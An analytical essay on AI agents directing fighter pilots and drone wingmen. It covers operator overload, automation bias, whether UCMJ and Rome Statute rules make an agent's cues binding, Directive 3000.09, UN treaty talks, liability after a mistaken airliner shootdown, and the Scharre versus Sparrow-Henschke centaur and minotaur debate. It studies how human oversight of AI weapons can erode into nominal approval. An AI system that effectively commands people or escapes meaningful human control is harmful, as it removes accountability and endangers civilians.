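Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, said at a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that operators already face a mental load that is "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything required of them in real time (quoted in Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He was speaking of military operators in general and gave no measurements from CCA pilots. For drones, he warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force connects all the sensors.

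Losey reported that Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, had given a similar warning in 2022. She wrote that the Air Force had to make sure pilots could direct drone wingmen without becoming overwhelmed. By the time Cropsey spoke, two designs were in production, but Trevithick found it unclear how many drones the Air Force expected one person to manage. Past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter.

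In the earlier illustration, a pilot took 9 seconds to check and veto an AI's proposal. If each drone sent him one proposal a minute that needed the same check, three drones would take up 27 seconds of every minute, leaving him 33 seconds to fly his own jet and follow the fight. Eight would take 72 seconds, so he could not keep up. These averages understate the difficulty, because several drones will often detect the same enemy and send their proposals together. If three arrive at once and each must be answered within 10 seconds, he can properly check only one.

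Search is often asked how many drones he can fly at once. He says one if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. He also describes a fighter pilot who is racing to intercept an enemy and has time for only one input every five minutes. If that pilot had three drones and took them in turn, each would wait 15 minutes between orders. With eight, each would wait 40 minutes, and the fight would probably be over by then. He could address all eight in a single order, but the software would then have to decide which drone did what.

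Evidence from less busy operators is a poor guide to these limits. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) reports that Collins Aerospace, one of the software suppliers, flew a YFQ-42A for four hours under a single operator on the ground. That operator had only one drone to control and no aircraft of his own to fly.

Simulators could provide better evidence. Defense News' *Navy F35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* describes pilots practising combat alongside simulated drones. Researchers could add drones one at a time in a simulator like this and mix a few bad proposals with the good ones. The useful limit would be the number of drones at which pilots began to approve the bad proposals, and pilots might reach it well before they felt overloaded.

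Cropsey's remedy is to simplify the pilot's decisions. He compared the ideal system to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but easy to use, and said that choosing where to point, what to shoot and where to go should be "largely intuitive". A simple display would save the pilot time by leaving things out. Suppose eight drones detect twenty aircraft and the screen shows only the three that the software ranks as most urgent. The pilot can choose freely among those three without knowing that one of the other seventeen is more dangerous. The pilot may also come to accept the first option on the list out of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

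### Whether the pilot is still leading

A pilot who approves proposals without time to check them commands in name only. He may be in a weaker position than the Gripen pilot, who had only one agent to watch and sat in the aircraft it was flying.

One reply is that no flight lead checks everything a wingman does. When Vicars flew as an F-16 wingman, his flight lead left the method to him and still kept command. By this standard, a pilot leads his drones if he sets their goals and limits and can change them when the fight changes. That takes far less time than checking every manoeuvre.

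The reply is a good one for manoeuvres, but it depends on the wingman understanding the order as the lead meant it. Search points out that a lead can expect a human wingman to assume what a reasonable person would assume, or to remember what the training school taught, but can expect neither from an agent. A human wingman told to patrol an area that has just lost a corner would know to stay out of the corner. The lead of an agent may have to anticipate the problem and cover it in the order, which uses up some of the time that broad orders were supposed to save.

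The reply also does not cover weapons. The Air Force has promised that a human will decide on every release, so it cannot treat that choice as a matter of method and leave it to the agent. If pilots had to check only proposed shots, their workload would be much more manageable. Eight drones that each proposed one shot every ten minutes would take up 72 seconds of the pilot's time every ten minutes, instead of 72 seconds every minute. A designer could therefore let the agents manoeuvre freely within set limits and save the pilot's attention for the shots, provided they were not all proposed at once.

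Drones may also give the pilot more time to think. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), an article on the law of war, describes CCAs as a way to draw fire, extend the reach of sensors and give pilots extra seconds before they decide whether to strike. Suppose a drone with the same sensors as the pilot's jet flies 20 kilometres ahead of it, and an enemy approaches at a closing speed of 600 metres per second. The drone detects the enemy about 33 seconds before the jet would. But if three drones each send the pilot a proposal that takes 9 seconds to check, checking them uses 27 of those seconds and leaves 6.

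A pilot may not be the only person giving his drones orders. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, asks whether CCAs will answer only to a pilot or also to the command centres that run an air campaign. It calls for a clear concept of mission command for autonomous aircraft. Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Trevithick reports that the US services also want to be able to pass control of drones to one another during operations. A pilot relying on a drone to cover his left side might then see it turn away because a distant headquarters had given it another task. He would need to know at once that someone else had ordered the turn, or he might waste time trying to correct it as a fault.

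## Whether a machine can lawfully command a pilot

When a distant headquarters redirects a pilot's drone, the instruction is binding because a human commander has authorized it and is accountable for it. An AI agent holds no rank and cannot stand trial, so a pilot's duty to follow its instructions must come from another source.

Suppose the agent aboard a fighter tells the pilot to turn north and fire at a target. He might have to obey because the agent is his superior and has given him an order. Or he might have to obey because his squadron commander told him before take-off to follow the agent's cues, in which case the order is the commander's and the agent only supplies the details. The pilot does the same thing either way, but existing law recognises only the commander's order.

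Civil aviation regulators already require pilots to follow an advisory from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The computer decides only whether that means climbing or descending. A commander who ordered her squadron to follow an AI agent would be applying the same arrangement to a much wider range of decisions.

### The duty to obey

Articles 90 to 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, cover disobedience. Article 90 punishes anyone who wilfully disobeys the lawful command of a superior commissioned officer. Article 91 covers disobedience of warrant officers and sergeants, but only by enlisted members and other warrant officers, so it does not apply to an Air Force fighter pilot, who is a commissioned officer. Article 92, the broadest, punishes failure to obey a general order or regulation,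 failure to obey any other lawful order from "a member of the armed forces", and dereliction of duty.

An AI agent is neither a commissioned officer nor a member of the armed forces. A pilot who ignored an instruction that came only from the agent would therefore not have disobeyed anyone. Roper described ARTUµ as a mission commander, but that did not give it a commission.

A commander can still give an order through software. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the official guide to applying the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the form of an order and the way it reaches the subordinate don't matter, provided he can understand it. If the commander picks a target herself and the agent relays her order to a particular pilot, his deliberate refusal could violate Article 90, which carries a maximum penalty of death in wartime. If she has told the whole squadron to follow the agent's cues,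 the Manual places a breach under Article 92, because Article 90 covers only orders directed at a specific person. A pilot could then be convicted even if he only forgot the order.

Courts-martial generally presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, unless it plainly directs a crime. But a commander who gives a standing order to follow an agent does not know what that order will require. TCAS can produce only a handful of instructions, and engineers can test them all. "Fire when the agent cues you" covers every target the agent might choose, including some that it would be a crime to attack. The order could be lawful in general and still not justify a particular shot, so a pilot who can see that the cue points at an airliner must hold his fire.

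The order must also be compatible with the final authority that Air Force flying rules give the pilot over his own jet. He could refuse a turn that would leave him without enough fuel to get home but, as with a Navy mission commander's orders, he could not reject a plan just because he disliked the tactics. The rules may soon cover agents more fully, since Search reported in War on the Rocks that Air Force headquarters is changing its flying publications to accommodate autonomous aircraft.

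### Responsible command

International law deals with command through the commander's responsibilities. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, defines the armed forces of a party to a conflict as organised forces "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". They must also have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Article 87 obliges states to make commanders prevent breaches by the people under them, report any that occur and, where appropriate, start proceedings against the offenders.

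A software agent could do part of this work, such as refusing to cue a shot at anything inside an airliner corridor. But it cannot answer to a state for its subordinates' conduct, so a force headed by an agent would not meet the definition in Article 43.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, attaches criminal liability to the commander's duties. A military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if three conditions hold:

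- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them for investigation.
- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The article covers anyone "effectively acting as a military commander", so the court can try a militia leader with no formal rank. The article still excludes an AI agent that runs a fight in practice, because under Article 25 the court can try only natural persons.

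Sweden, where Saab builds the Gripen, is a party to both treaties, and the United States is a party to neither. Both countries are parties to the Third Geneva Convention, which lets militia members claim prisoner-of-war status only if, among other conditions, their group is "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates".

None of these texts requires a human to think of every instruction. Staff officers have long drafted and sent orders in their commander's name, and an agent could do something similar if the commander above it kept enough control to carry out her duties under Article 87. Her claim to that control is strong if she can see what the agent is telling her pilots and withdraw her order during the flight, but weak if she signed the order a month ago and the supplier has changed the software twice since. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the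 Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility by dividing the decision among several parties, and a standing order of this kind would divide it further.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on the use of force by autonomous systems. It applies to armed aircraft with people aboard as well as to drones, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

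The directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. A pilot who has three seconds to consider a cue might exercise appropriate judgement in one situation but not in another.

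One of the more concrete design rules requires the display to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. In an American version of the Gripen test, the pilot's screen would therefore have to show whether the signal to fire was a recommendation or an instruction. Another rule requires a system to keep an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, and to stop or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot.

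Senior officials examine some categories of weapon system more closely than others. The 2012 version of the directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 definition is almost the same. An autonomous system normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms can require a new review. A semi-autonomous system, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, needs neither approval. A supervised system that defends a crewed aircraft against an urgent attack, for example by shooting at incoming missiles, is also exempt.

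An agent that cues a shot and waits for the pilot to fire would probably count as semi-autonomous, provided the pilot selects the target. His trigger pull would then exempt the system from the senior review, even if he had no time to check the target and just accepted the agent's choice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more scrutiny to the part of the system that most influenced the shot.

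The directive also imposes a duty of care on people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons. In the squadron example, that duty covers both the commander who ordered reliance on the agent and the pilot who fired. The directive has no category for a machine that directs a person.

#### The 2026 revision

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. No replacement appears to have become public since, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

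The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and an accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises "clear lines of accountability". This wording suggests that AI should be subject to the chain of command rather than hold a position in it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum also keeps accountability for AI within the military instead of giving it to outside regulators.

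A faster approval process could still weaken the human's role. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International negotiators have not agreed on a rule either. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful or indiscriminate weapons, met in Geneva in November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a UN group of government experts had already drafted "elements for an instrument" that could serve as the basis for a treaty, and campaigners wanted the conference to allow one year to negotiate it.

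The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

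The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate outside it, as governments did for the 1997 ban on landmines, but the countries building AI-flown fighters would be free to stay out.

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a pilot who fires when the AI cues him. Human Rights Watch and its partners define these weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". A pilot's trigger pull is human input, however little thought he gives it. To cover him, negotiators would have to require that a human be present and also specify what he must know and how much time he must have.

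### If the target is a civilian aircraft

Suppose the squadron commander has ordered her pilots to fire on the agent's cues unless they have reason to doubt them. The agent classifies a contact 60 km away as a hostile bomber and cues a shot. The pilot sees a hostile symbol on his display and fires three seconds later. The contact was an airliner whose transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, had failed.

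Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If the pilot had 20 seconds to spare and could have asked a radar aircraft about the contact, he probably did too little. If the contact seemed about to fire on him, he may have had only three seconds. He is unlikely to be convicted of a war crime in either case, because the Rome Statute requires an intentional attack on civilians or civilian objects, and he honestly believed he was shooting at a bomber.

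An American court-martial could still convict him of dereliction, or of a homicide offence based on negligence, if a careful pilot would have checked. The commander's order would help his defence, because American military rules make obedience to orders a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. That defence would be much stronger if he fired at a target in cloud 60 km away that his display marked as hostile than if he fired at an airliner he could see.

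The commander is liable under Article 28 only if her forces commit a crime. If the pilot made an honest mistake, there may be no such crime, and the agent cannot commit one. Prosecutors would do better to examine the commander's own conduct. Suppose tests had shown that the agent mistook 1 in 50 airliners with failed transponders for bombers, and she sent the squadron to fight beneath a busy air route without telling the pilots about the results. She could then be charged with dereliction for that decision, even if the pilot had committed no offence.

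American courts give developers of military equipment strong protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter co-pilot sued the manufacturer after he drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This test is harder to apply to a trained agent than to a hatch, because the government can hardly approve every choice the agent will make. A court might therefore find that no precise specification covered a mistaken cue from the agent.

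But the developer might have a second defence, because the shot was fired in combat. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Victims' relatives sued the US government and companies that built the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, largely because the law bars suits arising from combat.

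Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, so its responsibility does not depend on whether the pilot or the agent chose the target. Victims' families may still wait years for money and never receive an admission of fault. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Flight 655 victims without accepting legal liability.

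Legal writers disagree about how much of the resulting gap comes from the technology. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, describes gaps over targeting mistakes as inevitable. The airliner case partly supports both views. The requirement of intent would also protect a pilot who made the same mistake with no AI aboard, so managing the agent better would not remove that protection. But proving the commander's negligence depends on choices the air force can make, such as keeping the test results and recording which version of the agent was flying.

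### If the pilot ignores a correct cue

Suppose an enemy fighter is approaching the same pilot and his wingman. The agent cues a shot, but the symbol has just changed from "unknown" to "hostile", and the pilot waits for a second source to confirm it. The enemy fires first and kills the wingman.

The pilot has committed no war crime, because the law of war does not oblige a side to shoot at a lawful target. Any case against him would fall under his own country's military law and depend heavily on whether he had been ordered to follow the cue. If the agent only gave advice, he disobeyed no order, and prosecutors would have to show that he neglected some other duty, such as protecting his wingman. If the commander had ordered the squadron to fire on cues, prosecutors could charge him under Article 92.

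The pilot would reply that the order allowed for doubt and that he had doubts. The investigators would know by then that the target was hostile, which could make his doubts look less reasonable than they were. His authority as pilot in command would not help him, since he held fire for a tactical reason. The developer, the commander and the state would bear little responsibility, because the agent was right and obeying the order to follow it would have saved the wingman.

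The order therefore gives a pilot a defence if he follows a bad cue and counts against him if he ignores a good one. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a contact is an airliner. If he fires and it is one, he kills everyone aboard but has a defence. If he holds fire, there is a 90 percent chance that he has ignored a correct cue and that the order counts against him. A pilot thinking mainly of his own legal position would fire, even though a 10 percent chance of destroying an airliner should normally stop him.

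A commander could reduce this pressure by writing a clear exception into the order, as regulators did for TCAS. She might require pilots to hold fire whenever they had a specific reason for doubt, and promise not to punish a refusal made in good faith. Pilots would lose some shots as a result, and possibly some wingmen. The exception would also need a limit, because a pilot who could refuse over any vague unease would again be treating the cue as advice.

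### Who ends up with the blame

Legal liability and blame often fall on different people. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system he barely controlled. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

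One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed largely on operator error. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close a valve. The operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions that the automation had usually handled.

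The pilot in the airliner case is in a similar position. The agent chose the target and pointed the jet, and he had three seconds to decide. But the flight recorder shows when he pulled the trigger, while the reasons for the agent's choice lie in software that may be secret and hard for even its makers to interpret. An investigator can establish the pilot's part in a day but might need a year to trace the error to a flaw in the training simulator, and the law would probably still protect the company that built it.

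Surveys suggest that the public is more lenient toward operators than Elish's examples imply. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied the autonomy of a military drone system and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. Blame for the operator fell as the system's autonomy rose. Interpersonal trust also fell, but trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

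This result is compatible with Elish's claim, which is about blame that exceeds control. Suppose greater autonomy cuts an operator's influence over a strike from 100 percent to 10 percent, and the blame people assign him falls from 100 to 60 on some scale. He is blamed less, as in the experiments, but still takes six times his share. To test for a crumple zone, researchers would need to measure both blame and control in the same cases. In addition, the participants were members of the public judging drone operators, whereas a fighter pilot would face investigators from his own service, which bought the software and may want to keep using it.

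Whether an agent violated a norm may affect blame more than whether the agent is human. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found in two studies that people blamed agents who violated a norm more than those who followed it, by about the same amount for humans and machines. In a third study, blaming one party more led people to blame the other less.

If that pattern holds in a squadron, a standing order would shift public blame in the same direction as legal risk. People will tend to blame the agent and excuse a pilot who fires on a mistaken cue, because he followed the order. If he ignores a correct cue, he has broken the order, and the agent has made no mistake that could take some of the blame off him. He is then more likely to become the scapegoat, even though he used his own judgement.

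Search, who argues for an agent manual, says the Air Force should spell out operators' responsibility for an agent's behaviour as conditions change. Otherwise, he warns, they will have no reason to trust these systems or take responsibility for them. The commander of the squadron in these examples could put much of that in the order itself, including the software version and kinds of target it covers and the checks she expects before a shot. If one of those checks takes nine seconds and the agent usually cues five seconds before the last chance to fire, the mismatch will be recorded in an order she has signed before takeoff.

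## The case for and against putting pilots under machine direction

A squadron commander probably has the legal authority, within limits, to order her pilots to follow an AI agent's cues, but that does not settle whether she should. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke think military commanders will often have strong moral reasons to put people under a machine's direction. They were answering Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Scharre had argued that a human directing machines fights better than either would alone.

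### The centaur argument

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre argued that a team of people and machines could have the strengths of both. Automation is fast and precise in the conditions its designers expected, but it copes badly with anything new. People are slower and make more routine mistakes, but they can adapt.

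He separates three jobs a person may do when a weapon is fired. The essential operator makes the weapon work. The moral agent judges whether the target is worth the harm. The fail-safe steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

Scharre's example comes from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, an F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at a suspected radar site in Serbia, and the weapon systems officer steered it remotely. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. He had done all three jobs at once. Scharre expects machines to take over the steering but thinks the other two jobs will be much harder to automate.

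Scharre's model for the future is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at American bases. Software tracks the rounds, aims the gun and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, but a person must confirm each target before the gun fires. Human involvement can stop one mistake from turning into many. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The people in the loop failed to prevent either loss, but they halted the system afterwards. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

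The term "centaur", for a team of human and machine, comes from chess. Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997 and a year later founded a form of the game in which people and software play as a team. Scharre wrote in 2016 that these teams beat both humans and computers playing alone. But he acknowledged in a note to the same report that a player with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. The pilot in the earlier missile example had 10 seconds. Scharre also predicted that people will need more time to contribute as computers improve, until they add nothing however long they have.

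Scharre had already applied the centaur idea to fighters in War on the Rocks' *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*. He called the pilot the greatest physical limit on an aircraft and also its greatest cognitive advantage, and proposed keeping the pilot's judgement but taking the pilot out of the aircraft. A jet flying from Guam to Taiwan spends over three and a half hours in transit each way, so a pilot limited to eight hours has less than an hour over the strait. An uncrewed jet with 16 hours' endurance has almost nine. Scharre calculated that keeping 16 fighters there continuously would take more than 500 crewed jets or fewer than 70 uncrewed ones. So even the centaur argument does not require a human aboard the aircraft that does the fighting.

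### Sparrow and Henschke's reply

Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that software already does many of the mental tasks of war well, such as combining sensor data and ranking targets, while robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun. If a team needs both kinds of work, it makes sense for the machine to decide and the people to do the physical work. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, and so does much long-haul trucking, in which software assigns the routes and people drive them.

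Their second premise is that when one side's software shortens the time between seeing a target and shooting at it, the other side has to speed up too, and that human deliberation is the easiest step to cut. A force that lets machines decide should therefore beat one that waits for people, which gives every military a reason to switch.

Scharre accepts much of this in a note on fast chess, so the disagreement is about how many military decisions are that rushed. Dodging a missile in a fighter is, but deciding which aircraft count as hostile, whether to enter a fight and when to go home may take minutes or hours. Scharre points out that even for a shot, a person only needs to authorise the target, since modern missiles steer themselves.

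The third premise is that reliable advice eventually acquires the force of an order. Automation bias partly explains this, but even an unbiased pilot would often have good reason to defer. If an agent correctly classifies 95 of every 100 contacts as hostile or harmless, the pilot manages 85, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree about 18 or 19 contacts. The agent will be right about 14 of these and the pilot about 4, so a pilot who always trusted his own judgement would endanger his wingmen more often than one who always deferred.

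Those 4 contacts are the reason to have a human fail-safe, but the pilot can save them only if he can tell them apart from the 14. He might do that by seeing an airliner's windows or hearing its crew on the radio.

The premise therefore gives a pilot good reason to follow most cues, but it does not turn the cues into orders. A patient who follows a doctor's advice is not under the doctor's command, and may stop following it on learning something the doctor missed. Sparrow and Henschke argue more convincingly that institutions can make advice work like orders. If a squadron treats every refused cue as a failure, its pilots will soon treat the cues as orders, even if the manual describes them as advice.

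They suspect that C-RAM, the gun Scharre uses as his model centaur, is really a minotaur, because an operator who is unlikely to contradict the machine is not directing it. To settle this, someone would have to count how many bad engagements its operators have refused.

### Whether the reply works in a fighter

Sparrow and Henschke grant that their first premise is weak in the air. Aircraft don't have to open doors or climb over rubble, and perception and navigation are relatively easy for machines there. A fighter pilot's physical work is mostly moving the controls, which AI agents have now done in the X-62A and the Gripen. The best arrangement depends on whether the pilot or the machine is better at each part of the job.

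| | The agent decides better | The pilot decides better |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent flies better** | Take the pilot out | The pilot directs and the agent flies |
| **The pilot flies better** | The agent directs and the pilot flies | The pilot does both |

A minotaur team, in which a machine directs humans, makes sense where the machine decides better but the humans are better at carrying out the decisions. Infantry soldiers are in that position for now. If the agent both decides and flies better than the pilot, the cockpit should be empty. Sparrow seems to accept this. In a US Army War College podcast debate with Scharre, *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023), he guessed that crewed fighters "have a limited future". The people serving the machine would then be the ground crew, who refuel, rearm and repair it between flights.

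But air forces already own large fleets of crewed jets. Scharre expected the F-35 to serve through the 2040s, and the F-16 has been flying since the 1970s. An air force might install an excellent agent in such a jet and keep the pilot only because the jet was designed to have one. This arrangement would be temporary, but it could last for a pilot's whole career.

### Reasons to keep the pilot aboard

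An enemy can jam the link to an uncrewed jet, so its designers must decide in advance what the jet may do when it loses contact. Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" jet attacks only targets that a human has already approved, and cannot use lethal force even to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" jet may also defend itself with limited force. A "fail-deadly" jet may pick new targets. With a pilot aboard, nobody has to make this choice, because jamming does not affect the wired connection between the pilot and the weapons.

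A pilot in a nearby jet could do much the same over a short-range link. Scharre argued that such a link would not need to carry much data. He showed a 12-kilobyte image of an airstrike in Iraq that was clear enough to tell a tank from a bus, and wrote that a 1990s 56K modem could send two of these a second. He appears to have confused bits with bytes. Such a modem carries at most 7 kilobytes a second, so each image would take about 1.7 seconds. This delay could matter a great deal in a fight between jets, though it hardly matters when the target is a parked missile launcher.

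A pilot aboard may also notice something the designers did not foresee, as the F-15E officer did. Scharre adds that people are hard to hack, because they can ignore an instruction that makes no sense, such as an order to attack their own base. But the F-15E officer had a picture of the target and nine seconds to use it. A pilot fighting beyond visual range may have only a symbol, drawn by the same software that is directing him to shoot.

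*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operator problems. It argues that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. If so, the designers of a fighter's display largely determine whether its pilot can act as a fail-safe.

Legal responsibility is a poor reason to keep a pilot aboard. Somebody must answer for the shot, but a commander on the ground can do that. An air force that endangered a pilot mainly to have someone to hold responsible would be treating him very badly.

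The remaining reason to keep a pilot aboard is distrust of the agent. Sparrow said in the debate that he used to ask people who predicted that AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew. He "couldn't get many takers". They may have been sentimental, or they may have trusted the software less than they claimed. If an air force keeps a pilot aboard because it distrusts the agent, the pilot must be able to overrule it. Otherwise, the air force risks the pilot's life for no benefit.

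Jamming, surprises and distrust are therefore reasons to have a pilot who can refuse the agent's directions, and give little support for requiring him to obey. He could still routinely follow its directions on tactics, such as turns and timing, while deciding for himself whether a target may be attacked and keeping the power to switch the agent off.

### The moral case for machine direction

Sparrow and Henschke's moral case for machine direction is that it could save lives and make victory more likely. Faster and more accurate identification of targets should reduce friendly-fire deaths. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary risk, and a team that shoots first gives the enemy fewer chances to shoot. If the cause is just, there is also a strong moral reason to field the force most likely to win.

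The friendly-fire argument depends on error rates that nobody has published for fighters. Scharre warns that even a tiny rate can be misleading. A 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft would mean 200 attacks over two million encounters. If human crews made the same mistake twice as often, they would make 400 such attacks, so machine direction would still prevent 200. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) defends such comparisons between humans and machines, and rejects stubborn pessimism about the technology as firmly as blind optimism.

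Average error rates don't show how mistakes are distributed. When one pilot misreads a contact, the next may well read it correctly. But a flaw in an agent is present in every jet that runs the same software, so several mistaken attacks may happen before anyone understands the first. This is a good argument for having a pilot who can refuse the agent's instructions, even when the agent has the better record.

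The duty to protect crews is a stronger argument for removing pilots from the aircraft than for putting them under machine direction, since an empty aircraft can be shot down without killing a pilot. Some writers add that leaving the killing to machines would spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's values. Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, doubts this in *Conscientious Centaurs*, arguing that people may come to feel responsible for what their machine partners do.

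Anyone who believes in his own cause can appeal to a just war, and that includes most aggressors. The argument also works only while one side has the better machines. Once both sides have adopted them, neither gains much, and the fighting may go too fast for anyone to supervise. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there were no good answers on how to control escalation in such a war, or how to end it. Sparrow and Henschke themselves ask whether states should consider an international ban on minotaur teams, though they are unsure that one is feasible.

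### The moral objections

Sparrow and Henschke address objections to their own case, including one based on Immanuel Kant's view that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never solely as tools. It is hard to see how a machine could show a pilot that respect. They reply that human commanders also send people to die for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist.

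The reply rebuts the idea that it is always wrong to risk a soldier's life for a military aim, but it is weaker on consent. A pilot who joined ten years ago agreed to take orders from officers, and probably never thought about taking them from software. An air force could fix this for new recruits by telling them plainly that they would be agreeing to both.

The reply also holds only if a person has decided what the pilot's life is worth. In the U-2 test, the developers effectively did so when they set the agent's penalty for losing the aircraft. They could have explained the number to the pilot and changed it if he objected. If how much an agent would risk his life instead emerged from training and nobody could state it, no human would have weighed his life, and the comparison with a human commander would no longer hold.

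A second objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power. A machine's power over a pilot looks arbitrary because the machine cannot give reasons or respond to the pilot's. Sparrow and Henschke answer that soldiers are arguably already subject to the arbitrary power of their superiors.

This is their least convincing reply. Although a flight lead gives no reasons in the middle of a fight, and his wingman just answers "Two!", the wingman can ask for the reasons afterwards, the lead can admit a mistake, and a court-martial can try an officer who gives a criminal order. Because of these checks, military power, though harsh, is not arbitrary in the way the objection means.

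Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, would authorise AI systems for combat if they provide clear, explainable reasoning for their actions. That would help a pilot check a cue, but an agent that explained its own reasons and ignored his would still not be reasoning with him. A human commander could make up for this if she reviewed the agent's decisions, listened to complaints and could withdraw her order to follow it. Sparrow said in a 2024 conversation with Lushenko and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, that computers would not be able to explain to a grieving relative why a son had come home in a body bag.

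The remaining objection is that putting a person under a machine seems to treat the machine as worth more than the person. Sparrow and Henschke admit they find this feeling hard to shake. A general and a lieutenant both know that the general's rank does not make him worth more as a person, but the comparison with human commanders does not remove the feeling.

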